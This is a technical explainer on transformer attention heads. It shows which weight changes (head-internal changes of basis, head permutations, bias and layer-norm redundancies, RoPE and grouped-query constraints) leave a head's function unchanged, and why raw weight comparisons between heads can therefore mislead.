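# Comparing attention heads by their weights when different weights compute the same function

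## Attention heads, their weight matrices and what people infer from comparing them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. A head's weights are four matrices of numbers, learned in training, that determine what the head computes.

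Researchers often compare these matrices to find out whether two heads do the same thing, because they can do so without choosing texts to run through the model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that findings from chosen sentences depend on those sentences, whereas an analysis of the weights can describe the model without reference to any input. However, many different sets of matrices produce exactly the same computation, which makes the comparison difficult.

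### How a head computes its output

A transformer represents each token by a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). Every layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers added.

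A head works in a smaller space of d_h dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small). Its query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each have d_h rows and d columns. Its output matrix, W_O, has d rows and d_h columns. If x_i is the residual vector at position i, written as a column, the head proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i at every position.
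2. For each pair of positions it computes a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h. Position i has scores only for itself and for earlier positions, because the model predicts text from left to right.
3. The softmax function turns the scores of position i into positive weights that sum to one: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).
4. The head averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

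The exponential in softmax exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 put more than 99.9% of the weight on the first token.

Code usually stacks the results r_i of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives the same output as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding up the products. "The output matrix of a head" means that head's block.

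Before the attention layer uses a residual vector, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. (Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction.) The x_i in the steps above is this normalized vector. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and the division only changes the vector's length. Folding matters for comparisons because the W_Q in a model's file differs from the W_Q after folding. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a widely used weight-based score for pairs of heads changed substantially under a standard preprocessing that simplifies the weights.

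### The QK product and the OV product

Putting the steps together gives two formulas:

s_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / √d_h

output at position i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

A head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products, on which Elhage and colleagues built their account of attention. The QK product, W_Q^T W_K, determines the attention scores, and so where the head attends. The OV product, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes for each token it attends to. Both are d × d matrices with rank at most d_h. In GPT-2 small, each has 589,824 entries and rank at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

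Rotary position encoding (RoPE) changes the formula for the scores. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, which puts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K. The QK product alone therefore no longer determines the scores.

Elhage and colleagues found an error in a one-layer model that shows how separate a head's QK and OV products are. The head helped the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK product made both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV product made attention to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the head could not match each preposition to its ending, it also raised the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

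The separation also means that two heads can be alike in one product and differ in the other. In one of their small models, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, meaning that the OV product raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to. Heads that copy can still attend to quite different tokens, so showing that two heads do the same job requires evidence about both products.

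### Frobenius norm and cosine similarity

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, written ‖A‖_F.

*Example.* Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (2, 0).
Then ‖A‖_F = √(1 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 3.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two matrices of the same shape point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two Frobenius norms. The value runs from −1 (one matrix is a negative multiple of the other) through 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (one is a positive multiple of the other).

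For example, let B have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), so that ‖B‖_F is also 3. The products of the matching entries of A and B add up to 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4, so the cosine similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44.

For large matrices, cosine similarities far below 0.44 can be notable. A query matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries, and the cosine similarity of two random matrices of that size is typically within about 0.005 of zero. *Raw weight comparison* means applying such a measure, or a simple distance, to the stored matrices entry by entry, without accounting for the different ways the same computation can be stored. Other measures compare the matrix products, or the subspaces that a head reads from and writes to.

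### Three inferences from similar weights

**Two heads in one model do the same job.** In *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) wanted to shrink models by letting heads share weights. They joined each head's W_Q and W_K into one matrix and computed the cosine similarity between these matrices. In their examples, the heads with the most similar weights also had similar attention patterns on three different datasets. They matched each head with the most similar head in an earlier layer, ranked the pairs by similarity, and gave each of the most similar pairs a single set of query, key and value matrices.

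They tested the replacement on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, two families of open models. With 30% sharing, the smaller Llama 2 model kept 99.5% of its average score on five reasoning tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unmodified model scored about what guessing would give on two of the tests (33% with three possible answers and 50% with two). On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the score fell from 46.7% to 43.4% with 10% sharing and to 26.5%, close to guessing, with 30%. So at 30% sharing, at least, many of the matched heads were not interchangeable.

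In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used the OV product to study a similar question. Several heads in one layer of a four-layer language model attended to the preceding token, and the researchers wanted to know whether these heads carried the same information. They measured the cosine similarity between the heads' OV products and compared the results with random matrices. Only one pair was clearly more similar than expected by chance. They considered this, together with other measurements, weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information.

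People also compare weights to infer whether fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task, changed a head. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of systems that find names in text, compares raw weights by flattening each head's W_Q, W_K and W_V into vectors and reporting their cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, worked with the OV product instead. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to recognise flowers, pets or birds, then compared the main directions in which each head of the last four layers writes. These directions hardly moved, so the team concluded that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the model already has. They then took the small difference between the old and new OV products, and a language model judged that most of the directions in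 it matched the new task. After training on flowers, for instance, they corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers". A head can therefore score as nearly unchanged even when the small change contains what it learned.

**People compare weights to infer whether two released models share an origin or a mechanism.** *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by Yoon and colleagues, looks for a shared origin. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the method takes the standard deviation of the attention parameters in each layer and compares the resulting profiles between models. The profiles of Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, far above the other pairs shown, and Yoon and colleagues read this as a sign that one model derives from the other. The comparison reduces each matrix type to one number per layer, so even if this reading is right,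 it does not identify any particular head that the two models share.

Saying that two heads share a mechanism is different from saying that their models share an ancestor, since separately trained models can arrive at heads that do the same thing. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, study separately trained models and warn that models computing the same function can have weights that look dissimilar. To pair up the heads of two models, they compare QK and OV products rather than the stored matrices.

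### Two ways a comparison can mislead

Two attention heads can have different weights but compute the same function. For example, flipping the sign of every entry in a head's W_Q and W_K changes the sign of every query and key. The two minus signs cancel in every score, so the head attends exactly as before, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new query matrices is −1, the lowest possible value. Many other changes to the weights also preserve the computation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes under the name "parameter space symmetries".

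Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, recognised the problem when they looked for redundancy between heads. They wrote that comparing query matrices or key matrices "does not suffice", and used the QK products instead. They added up the QK products of a layer's heads in BERT-base, an older language model with 12 heads per layer. A third of the available dimensions captured almost all of the combined matrix, which they took as a sign that the heads' attention depends on common features.

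Heads that compute different functions can also look alike. Suppose two heads have the same W_Q, W_K and W_V, but the W_O of one is the negative of the other's. Both attend to the same tokens, but one subtracts from the residual stream exactly what the other adds. Cao and colleagues' score for the pair would be a perfect 1, because it covers only W_Q and W_K. Trained models may well contain heads that subtract, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that remove information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

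All three inferences depend on a claim of weight-level reuse, which is that similar weights show the same mechanism being used again in another head, after fine-tuning, or in another released model. When does comparing weights support that claim, and when does the result reflect only how a model stores its computation or which of its matrices someone chose to compare?

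## Proofs: which changes to the weights leave an attention layer unchanged

Flipping the signs of both W_Q and W_K does not affect a head's attention, because the scores depend only on the product of the two matrices. In the smallest possible head, where d and d_h are both 1, W_Q and W_K are single numbers. If their product is 6, they could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, 0.1 and 60, or −2 and −3, and the head would attend in the same way. Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that such a head has two trainable numbers, but only their product has any effect.

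### Changing the basis inside a head

Larger heads have the same freedom, with matrices in place of numbers. Let M be any invertible d_h × d_h matrix, meaning that another matrix, M^{-1}, undoes its effect. Replace the query and key matrices as follows, where M^{-T} is the transpose of M^{-1}:

W_Q → M^{-T} W_Q

W_K → M W_K

The new QK product is

(M^{-T} W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

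Every query and every key has changed, but every score is the same as before. The value and output matrices allow the same manoeuvre with a second invertible matrix, N:

W_V → N W_V

W_O → W_O N^{-1}

(W_O N^{-1})(N W_V) = W_O W_V

Each of these replacements is a *head-internal change of basis*. The d_h coordinates of a query or key exist only inside the head, so the head can use any coordinate system for them as long as the dot products between queries and keys stay the same. M and N are independent, so either pair of matrices can change without the other. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this freedom to gauge invariance in particle physics, where different mathematical descriptions represent the same physical situation. Several papers on attention therefore call these changes gauge symmetries.

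If M is a rotation, M^{-T} equals M, so the query and key matrices rotate together. M can also be a scaling, which could, for example, make the keys ten times longer and the queries ten times shorter, or a shear, which adds a multiple of one key coordinate to another while the queries change to compensate. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 free parameters and a general 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096, so a comparison that corrects only for rotations accounts for less than half of them.

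### A 2 × 2 example

The example head has d = d_h = 2, and its query and key matrices are both the identity matrix I, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its QK product is also I. The table compares this head with four altered versions.

| Change | New W_Q (rows) | New W_K (rows) | Cosine with old W_Q | Cosine with old W_K | QK product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate both by 90 degrees | (0, −1), (1, 0) | (0, −1), (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | I |
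| Shear | (1, 0), (−10, 1) | (1, 10), (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | I |
| Scale | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) | (10, 0), (0, 10) | 1 | 1 | I |
| Flip the sign of W_K only | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | −I |

The rotated, sheared and scaled heads all attend exactly as the original does. Cosine similarity doesn't show this equivalence for the rotated and sheared heads. It does for the scaled head, because it doesn't depend on length, but a distance measure would not. The Frobenius norm of the difference between the old and new key matrices is 12.7, nine times the norm of the original key matrix.

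Flipping the sign of W_K alone reverses the sign of every attention score. Suppose the current token has the vector (2, 1) and two earlier tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The original head gives the token at (1, 0) about twice as much attention as the token at (0, 1), while the sign-flipped head gives it about half as much. Someone who compared only query matrices would wrongly conclude that the rotated head was unrelated to the original and that the sign-flipped head was identical to it.

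### Reordering heads

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads leaves the layer's output unchanged, provided that each head's four matrices move together. This reordering is called a *head permutation*. The 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer have 479,001,600 possible orders, and each layer can use a different one. Because a head's number is only a storage location, there is no reason to compare head 3 of one model with head 3 of another unless the models have some shared history.

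Head permutations and changes of basis can be applied in any sequence, and each can be undone. A set of changes with these properties is a group. Zhao and colleagues define a functional symmetry as the action of a group on a network's weights that leaves the output the same for every input. The *orbit* of a set of weights is every set of weights the group can turn it into. For the one-dimensional head above, the orbit under changes of basis is the curve of all pairs of numbers whose product is 6. In the 2 × 2 example, the rotated, sheared and scaled versions lie on the original's orbit, but the reversed version does not.

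### Why there are no other symmetries

We have seen that weights on the same orbit compute the same function. To learn anything from a difference between two heads, we also need the converse, that weights computing the same function are on the same orbit. Otherwise, heads with different QK and OV products might still behave identically.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved the converse for plain attention, which has no biases and no position encoding between queries and keys. Their theorem's two main conditions are that the matrices have full rank (rank d_h here) and that no two heads in the same layer have the same QK product. If two layers meet these conditions and give the same output for every sequence of vectors of every length, then permuting heads and changing the basis within heads can turn one layer into the other.

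The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the outputs of several heads add up to zero for every input, and all their QK products are different. Tran and colleagues showed that every OV product must then be zero. Heads that distribute attention differently cannot cancel each other on all inputs.
2. Now take two layers that compute the same function and subtract one from the other. The result is a larger layer whose output is always zero. If some head's QK product occurred in only one of the two layers, step 1 would force its OV product to be zero, which the rank condition rules out. So each head has exactly one partner in the other layer with the same QK product, and subtracting the partners' OV products must give zero as well.
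3. The partners therefore agree in both products. Whenever two pairs of full-rank matrices of these sizes have the same product, an invertible d_h × d_h matrix converts one pair into the other. That conversion is a head-internal change of basis.

The theorem concerns attention in which every token can attend to the whole sequence, whereas GPT-2 lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The result still applies to GPT-2, because the last token attends to the whole sequence, and in plain attention the order of the other tokens doesn't affect its output. Any token's output in the unrestricted layer therefore equals its output in the restricted layer when that token is placed last.

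Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate the theorem to cover layers with different numbers of heads. They show that, under the same conditions, two layers that compute the same function must have the same number of heads. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find the same group of symmetries by a different argument. They show that two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the changes to W_Q and W_K are independent of those to W_V and W_O. They also require full rank, along with "head-wise attention controllability", which, as its name suggests, concerns whether inputs can control each head's attention separately.

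For plain attention, then, the QK and OV products together describe a head completely. Two heads with different products must behave differently on some sequence of vectors, but the theorem covers all possible sequences, most of which a trained model never receives, so the heads may still behave identically on real text. The theorem also covers only exact equality and gives no measure of distance, so we can't use it to judge whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 between two QK products means that the heads behave similarly.

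### Low-rank heads and heads that share a QK product

Both conditions are necessary. Without full rank, some weights have no effect on the output. Suppose the second row of W_Q is zero, so the second coordinate of every query is zero. The second row of W_K can then contain anything, because every score multiplies the key's second coordinate by zero. Replacing a zero row of W_K with a nonzero one can raise its rank, which multiplying by an invertible M cannot do. In the extreme case, a head's OV product is zero, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream and its QK product is arbitrary.

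If two heads share a QK product, they have the same attention weights, and only the sum of their OV products affects the layer. Theus and colleagues use this fact to split one head into two that together compute the same function. Both new heads keep the original QK product, and their OV products are α and 1 − α times the original, for any number α. With α = 0.5, the two heads are equal halves of the original. With α = 3, they write in opposite directions and partly cancel. Two heads in one layer that differ only in the sign of W_O cancel completely, so removing both would not change the layer's output.

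Heads with identical attention weights can be mixed as well as split. Two such heads in GPT-2 small act as a single head with 128 internal dimensions. We can stack their value matrices and multiply the stack by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix N, then place their output matrices side by side and multiply the result by N⁻¹ on the right. This can mix the two heads and change both OV products, but the layer's output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV products of several heads that all attended to the preceding token. If those heads had attended identically, there would have been no fact about which information each one carried. The comparison becomes more meaningful as the heads' attention differs more.

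Tran and colleagues argue in both papers that exceptions to the conditions are negligible. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026), they write that the conditions hold "almost surely" and that the exceptions form an algebraic variety, the set of solutions to some polynomial equations. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve has no area, so randomly chosen starting weights will not fall in it.

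Training does not choose weights at random, though, so it could bring a model close to an exception. Morrow checked for loss of rank in small models trained on Shakespeare's text and found none. But the check added the smallest eigenvalue of W_Q W_Q^T to that of W_K W_K^T, so it would have missed a loss of rank that occurred in only one of the two matrices. Even without an exact exception, if two heads have almost the same QK product, exchanging part of their OV products changes the layer's output only slightly. Two layers that compute nearly the same function can therefore have heads with very different OV products.

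### How much freedom the weights have

M has d_h² entries, and so does N. If the matrices have full rank, each choice of M and N gives different weights, so every head's orbit has 2d_h² dimensions. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that gives

2 × 144 × 64² = 1,179,648

or about 1.18 million dimensions along which the weights can move while the function stays fixed. Wang and Wang likewise count over 1.1 million for a transformer with 110 million parameters. (With RoPE the contribution of W_Q and W_K falls from 4,096 to 64 per head, according to the same authors' *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026).) Reordering the heads adds no dimensions, but it does add copies: the 12 layers have about 10^104 combinations of head orders.

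These dimensions make up about 1% of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters. Morrow derives their share of the attention weights alone, which is 1/(2H) when d_h equals d divided by the number of heads H, or about 4% for 12 heads. Using more, smaller heads therefore leaves less redundancy.

Comparing raw weights can mislead even when only a small share of the directions in weight space leave the layer unchanged, because that share doesn't limit how far the weights can move in those directions. Suppose the 64 rows of a query matrix are about equally long and roughly perpendicular to one another. Applying the same random rotation to the query and key matrices leaves the head's function unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the old and new query matrices is typically within about 0.03 of zero.

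Wang and Wang also tested the symmetries on released GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from their group changed the models' outputs by no more than rounding error, while transformations from outside the group produced large errors. The preserved outputs are good evidence that the algebra applies to complete working models, with all their biases and normalization steps. The large errors are weaker evidence that the list of symmetries is complete, because they rule out only the transformations tested, so the claim of completeness depends on the proof.

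### Softmax and biases

Softmax adds another redundancy. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels when softmax divides by their sum. For instance, scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same attention weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

One consequence concerns biases, which are learned vectors that many models add to the queries, keys and values. With biases, the score of token i for token j, multiplied by √d_h, is

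(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T b_K

The last term does not involve x_j, so it adds the same amount to all the scores of token i and cancels in the softmax. Only this term contains the key bias b_K, so the key bias has no effect on what the model computes. The query bias b_Q has an effect because it also appears in the middle term, where it raises the scores of some tokens more than others.

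Morrow confirmed this in the training runs on Shakespeare. The gradient of the key biases, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in them, was zero up to rounding error. The gradient of the query biases was small but apparently more than rounding error. GPT-2 small stores 9,216 key biases, and a comparison that includes them is partly comparing numbers that have no effect on the model's output.

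Value biases affect the layer's output, but their effect cannot be assigned to any particular head. A token's attention weights sum to one, so a head with value bias b_V always adds the same vector, W_O b_V, wherever it attends. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models, adds the sum of these vectors over all the heads in a layer to the layer's output bias and sets the value biases to zero. The model still computes the same function.

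A change of basis inside a head must also transform the remaining biases. When W_Q becomes M^{-T} W_Q, b_Q must become M^{-T} b_Q, and the key bias must change in the same way as W_K. TransformerLens has an optional method for rewriting heads that handles matrices and biases together. It gives every input vector an extra coordinate that always equals 1 and attaches each bias to its matrix as an extra column. The QK product then has d + 1 rows and columns. Its last column multiplies the constant coordinate of the token that receives attention, so it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and can contain any numbers without changing the attention pattern.

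### Layer normalization

In models with layer normalization, the same effect makes part of the ordinary d × d product arbitrary as well. Subtracting the mean makes the entries of each vector add up to zero, before the learned factors and offsets come in. Let w be the vector whose entries are 1 divided by the learned factors. The dot product w · x_j then has the same value, c, for every token. Now choose any vector a with d_h entries and change the key matrix:

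W_K → W_K + a w^T

This adds the same vector, c·a, to every key, just as a key bias would. The attention weights stay the same, but the QK product changes by W_Q^T a w^T. The uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the inputs can be any vectors, and layer normalization restricts them.

Comparing QK products instead of raw matrices can still underestimate how similar two heads are. The earlier head whose query and key matrices are both I, with no learned factors or offsets, is an example. In two dimensions, layer normalization turns every vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), unless its two entries are equal. Adding 5 to both entries in the first row of W_K gives a matrix with rows (6, 5) and (0, 1), which leaves both of these vectors unchanged, as I does. The head therefore behaves as before, but the cosine similarity between the old and new QK products is only 0.63.

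Folding the learned factors and offsets into the neighbouring weights simplifies this freedom but does not remove it. The vector w becomes a vector of ones and c becomes zero, so adding any constant to a whole row of W_Q, W_K or W_V has no effect on the layer's output. This gives 64 free numbers per matrix, or 192 per head, and the OV product is affected too. Wang and Wang state that their symmetries persist through layer normalization, which is correct because normalization happens before the head applies its weights. But the group they give for a full model, a product of the groups for its layers, does not contain these extra changes.

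Preprocessing can choose one of the equivalent versions of the weights. Theus and colleagues write the subtraction of the mean as multiplication by a fixed matrix, I − (1/d)·11^T, where 1 is a vector of ones, and absorb it into the neighbouring weights. TransformerLens has an option that folds in the learned factors and then centres the weights by subtracting their mean. In the 2 × 2 example, centring turns both key matrices into the same matrix, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). This is one reason preprocessing can change a weight-based similarity score, as Yamagiwa and colleagues observed, even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

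RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the entries of a normalized vector need not add up to zero, and centring the weights would change what the model computes. The TransformerLens documentation therefore tells users to switch centring off for models with RMSNorm.

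## Proofs: how position encoding, shared keys and the residual stream change the symmetries

GPT-2 multiplies queries and keys together directly, so M and its inverse cancel in the score. Many newer models rotate queries and keys before multiplying them, let several heads use the same keys, or normalize the lengths of queries and keys. Each of these changes which weights compute the same function. Another symmetry, involving the residual stream, determines whether heads from two different models can be compared.

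### Why RoPE blocks most changes of basis

RoPE divides the d_h coordinates of every query and key into pairs. At position n, it turns pair p by an angle of nφ_p, where φ_p = 10000^{−2(p−1)/d_h} radians in the standard version. With d_h = 128, the first of the 64 pairs turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the last by about 0.0001 radians. Let Θ_n be the d_h × d_h matrix that performs all the rotations for position n. The score of token i for token j, multiplied by √d_h, is now

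(Θ_i W_Q x_i)^T (Θ_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T Θ_{j−i} W_K x_j

because turning back by i steps and forward by j steps amounts to turning by j − i steps. A change of basis inside the head turns the middle of this expression into

W_Q^T M^{-1} Θ_{j−i} M W_K

The rotation now separates M^{-1} from M. They cancel only if M commutes with the rotation, meaning that MΘ_n = Θ_n M for every relative distance n. When W_Q and W_K have full rank, no other M leaves the attention scores unchanged.

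For example, suppose a head's query and key matrices are both I, and its two coordinates form one RoPE pair. Suppose also that M doubles the key's first coordinate, while the query's first coordinate is halved. At distance zero, the score is still q_1k_1 + q_2k_2. But at a distance where RoPE rotates the pair by 90 degrees, the score changes from q_2k_1 − q_1k_2 to 2q_2k_1 − ½q_1k_2.

To find every M that commutes, it helps to treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number z, so that turning the pair by φ multiplies z by e^{iφ}. Any linear map from pair b to pair a has the form αz + βz̄, where z̄ is z with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. Rotating after the map gives e^{iφ_a}(αz + βz̄), and rotating before it gives αe^{iφ_b}z + βe^{−iφ_b}z̄. These agree for all z only if

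- α = 0 or e^{iφ_a} = e^{iφ_b}, and
- β = 0 or e^{iφ_a} = e^{−iφ_b}.

RoPE's angles per token are all different and lie between 0 and 1 radian, so β is always zero, and α is zero unless a and b are the same pair. Coordinates with different RoPE frequencies therefore cannot mix. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *GaugeRoPE* to compress stored keys.

Within each pair, M can therefore only rotate and scale, which is equivalent to multiplying by a complex number. The query and key rotate by the same angle, and their scaling factors are reciprocals. For d_h = 128, this leaves 64 angles and 64 scaling factors, so M has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384.

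RoPE is not applied to values, so N keeps all of its 16,384 dimensions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for equivalent weights that lose less accuracy when stored with fewer bits. It rotates the values but not the queries and keys, because RoPE leaves too few possible rotations of the queries and keys to be useful.

Even 128 dimensions of symmetry are enough to make raw weight comparison unreliable. Rotating every pair by 180 degrees flips the signs of W_Q and W_K. Rotating every pair by 90 degrees gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0 between the old and new query matrices, whatever they contain.

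### The proof that nothing else survives

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues proved that these changes, together with free changes to the OV pair and head permutations, are the only symmetries of a layer with RoPE. Like the theorem for plain attention, this one requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same attention scores on all inputs.

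The proof follows the plain one, except that each head has a separate score matrix for each relative distance. If the outputs of several such heads sum to zero for every input, multiplying out the softmax denominators gives an equation between exponentials of the inputs with polynomial coefficients. Tran and colleagues showed that if the heads have different sets of score matrices, this equation can hold for all inputs only if every OV product is zero. The heads of two equivalent layers therefore pair off as before, and paired heads have the same OV product and the same score matrices.

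It remains to show how the partners' weights are related. Say that one partner has W_Q and W_K and the other has AW_Q and BW_K. Equal score matrices require A^T Θ_n B = Θ_n, or equivalently

B = Θ_n^{-1} A^{-T} Θ_n

for every nonzero n. (At distance zero a token attends to itself, and only the symmetric part of the score matrix matters.) Morrow derives essentially the same condition. B does not depend on n, so the right-hand side must be the same for n = 1 and n = 2, which is possible only if A^{-T} commutes with Θ_1. Then B = A^{-T}, and B is one of the matrices M described above.

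The theorem covers attention in which tokens can attend in both directions. The argument that extended the plain theorem to GPT-2 fails under RoPE, because it requires that the order of earlier tokens has no effect. Wang and Wang still give the same group for the Llama and Qwen models, in which tokens attend only backwards.

Older position encodings do not change the symmetries. The original transformer added a position-specific vector of sines and cosines to each token vector before the first layer. Tran and colleagues point out that this shifts the inputs, and that every possible sequence of inputs is the shifted version of some other sequence. Two layers that give the same outputs on all shifted inputs therefore give the same outputs on all inputs. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors, so the count of 1.18 million free dimensions for GPT-2 small still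 holds.

The count of 128 is exact, but some other changes of basis are nearly symmetries. With d_h = 128, the 15 slowest pairs each turn by less than 6 degrees over 100 tokens. A moderate change of basis that mixes their 30 coordinates barely affects the scores between tokens at most 100 apart, but it can considerably change those between distant tokens.

### A QK product for every distance

With RoPE, the matrix W_Q^T Θ_n W_K determines a head's scores at relative distance n. The ordinary QK product, W_Q^T W_K, is the case n = 0. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits each of these matrices into W_Q^T W_K and a position-dependent remainder, W_Q^T (Θ_n − I) W_K, and uses their relative sizes to define a measure of positional capacity, ρ.

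Two RoPE heads that compute the same function and satisfy the theorem's conditions have the same W_Q^T W_K, but heads with the same W_Q^T W_K can compute different functions. In the example above, doubling one key coordinate and halving the matching query coordinate left W_Q^T W_K unchanged but changed the scores for most pairs of tokens. A cosine similarity of 1 between two heads' W_Q^T W_K products therefore shows only that the heads would attend alike if position had no effect. Tran and colleagues' own method for pairing heads uses W_Q^T W_K even in RoPE models, so it can miss these differences.

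If two full-rank heads agree exactly on two members of the family, W_Q^T W_K and W_Q^T Θ_1 W_K, they agree on all of it. Agreement on the first means that some invertible M connects the heads, and agreement on the second means that M commutes with Θ_1. M then commutes with every Θ_n, because Θ_n is Θ_1 applied n times. Approximate agreement on these two members doesn't guarantee approximate agreement on the rest. The slowest pair turns by only about 0.0066 degrees between neighbouring tokens but by about 66 degrees over 10,000 tokens, so heads that differ only in how they use this pair can be almost identical at distances 0 and 1 and still treat distant tokens differently.

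### Heads that share keys and values

Grouped-query attention (GQA) saves memory by sharing one key matrix and one value matrix among several query heads. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 64 query heads per layer in 8 groups, with d_h = 128. Multiplying a group's key matrix by M requires multiplying all eight of its query matrices by M^{-T} to compensate. Likewise, multiplying the group's value matrix by N requires multiplying all eight output matrices by N^{-1}. So there is one change of basis per shared key matrix and one per shared value matrix, instead of one of each per head.

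*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proved that without RoPE these are the only symmetries in the neighbourhood of a given set of weights, again assuming full rank and different QK products. The result doesn't cover permutations, because they move the weights outside that neighbourhood.

We can get the corresponding result for GQA with RoPE by writing out the shared matrices once per head. This gives an ordinary layer in which some heads have identical key and value matrices, so Tran and colleagues' theorem applies. Heads that share a full-rank key matrix before and after the change must use the same M, since M_1 W_K = M_2 W_K implies M_1 = M_2.

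The table gives the number of free dimensions in one layer with 64 query heads and d_h = 128. Morrow gives the same figures for the QK side under GQA, with and without RoPE.

| Attention layer | Free dimensions in W_Q and W_K | Free dimensions in W_V and W_O |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, no RoPE | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Separate keys and values, RoPE | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 groups, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 |
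| 8 groups, RoPE (as in Llama 2 70B) | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Sharing keys and values also restricts head permutations. A query head can swap places with another in its group, provided its W_Q and W_O move with it, and a whole group can swap with another group. A head cannot normally move to a different group, because it would use the wrong keys and values. The exception is when the two groups' keys differ only by a change of basis, and so do their values. This leaves about 3 × 10^41 orders for the 64 heads instead of about 10^89.

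In GQA, two heads in one group share a key matrix and a value matrix, so comparing those matrices gives a perfect score whatever the heads do. Comparing the heads' query matrices is more informative than usual, because these matrices are written in the same basis. If they are equal in one version of the weights, they are equal in every version. Rotating the basis does not change their cosine similarity, although scaling it can.

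Methods that align two GQA models have to respect the grouping. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) fits one rotation to each key matrix and all the query matrices that use it. If the model uses RoPE, this rotation exactly preserves the function only if it rotates each coordinate pair separately.

### Normalizing queries and keys

Large attention scores can make training unstable, so several recent series of models normalize each query and key before computing the scores. In the version that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, a head divides its query by the root mean square of the query's entries, rms(q), and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

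q → γ_q ⊙ q / rms(q)

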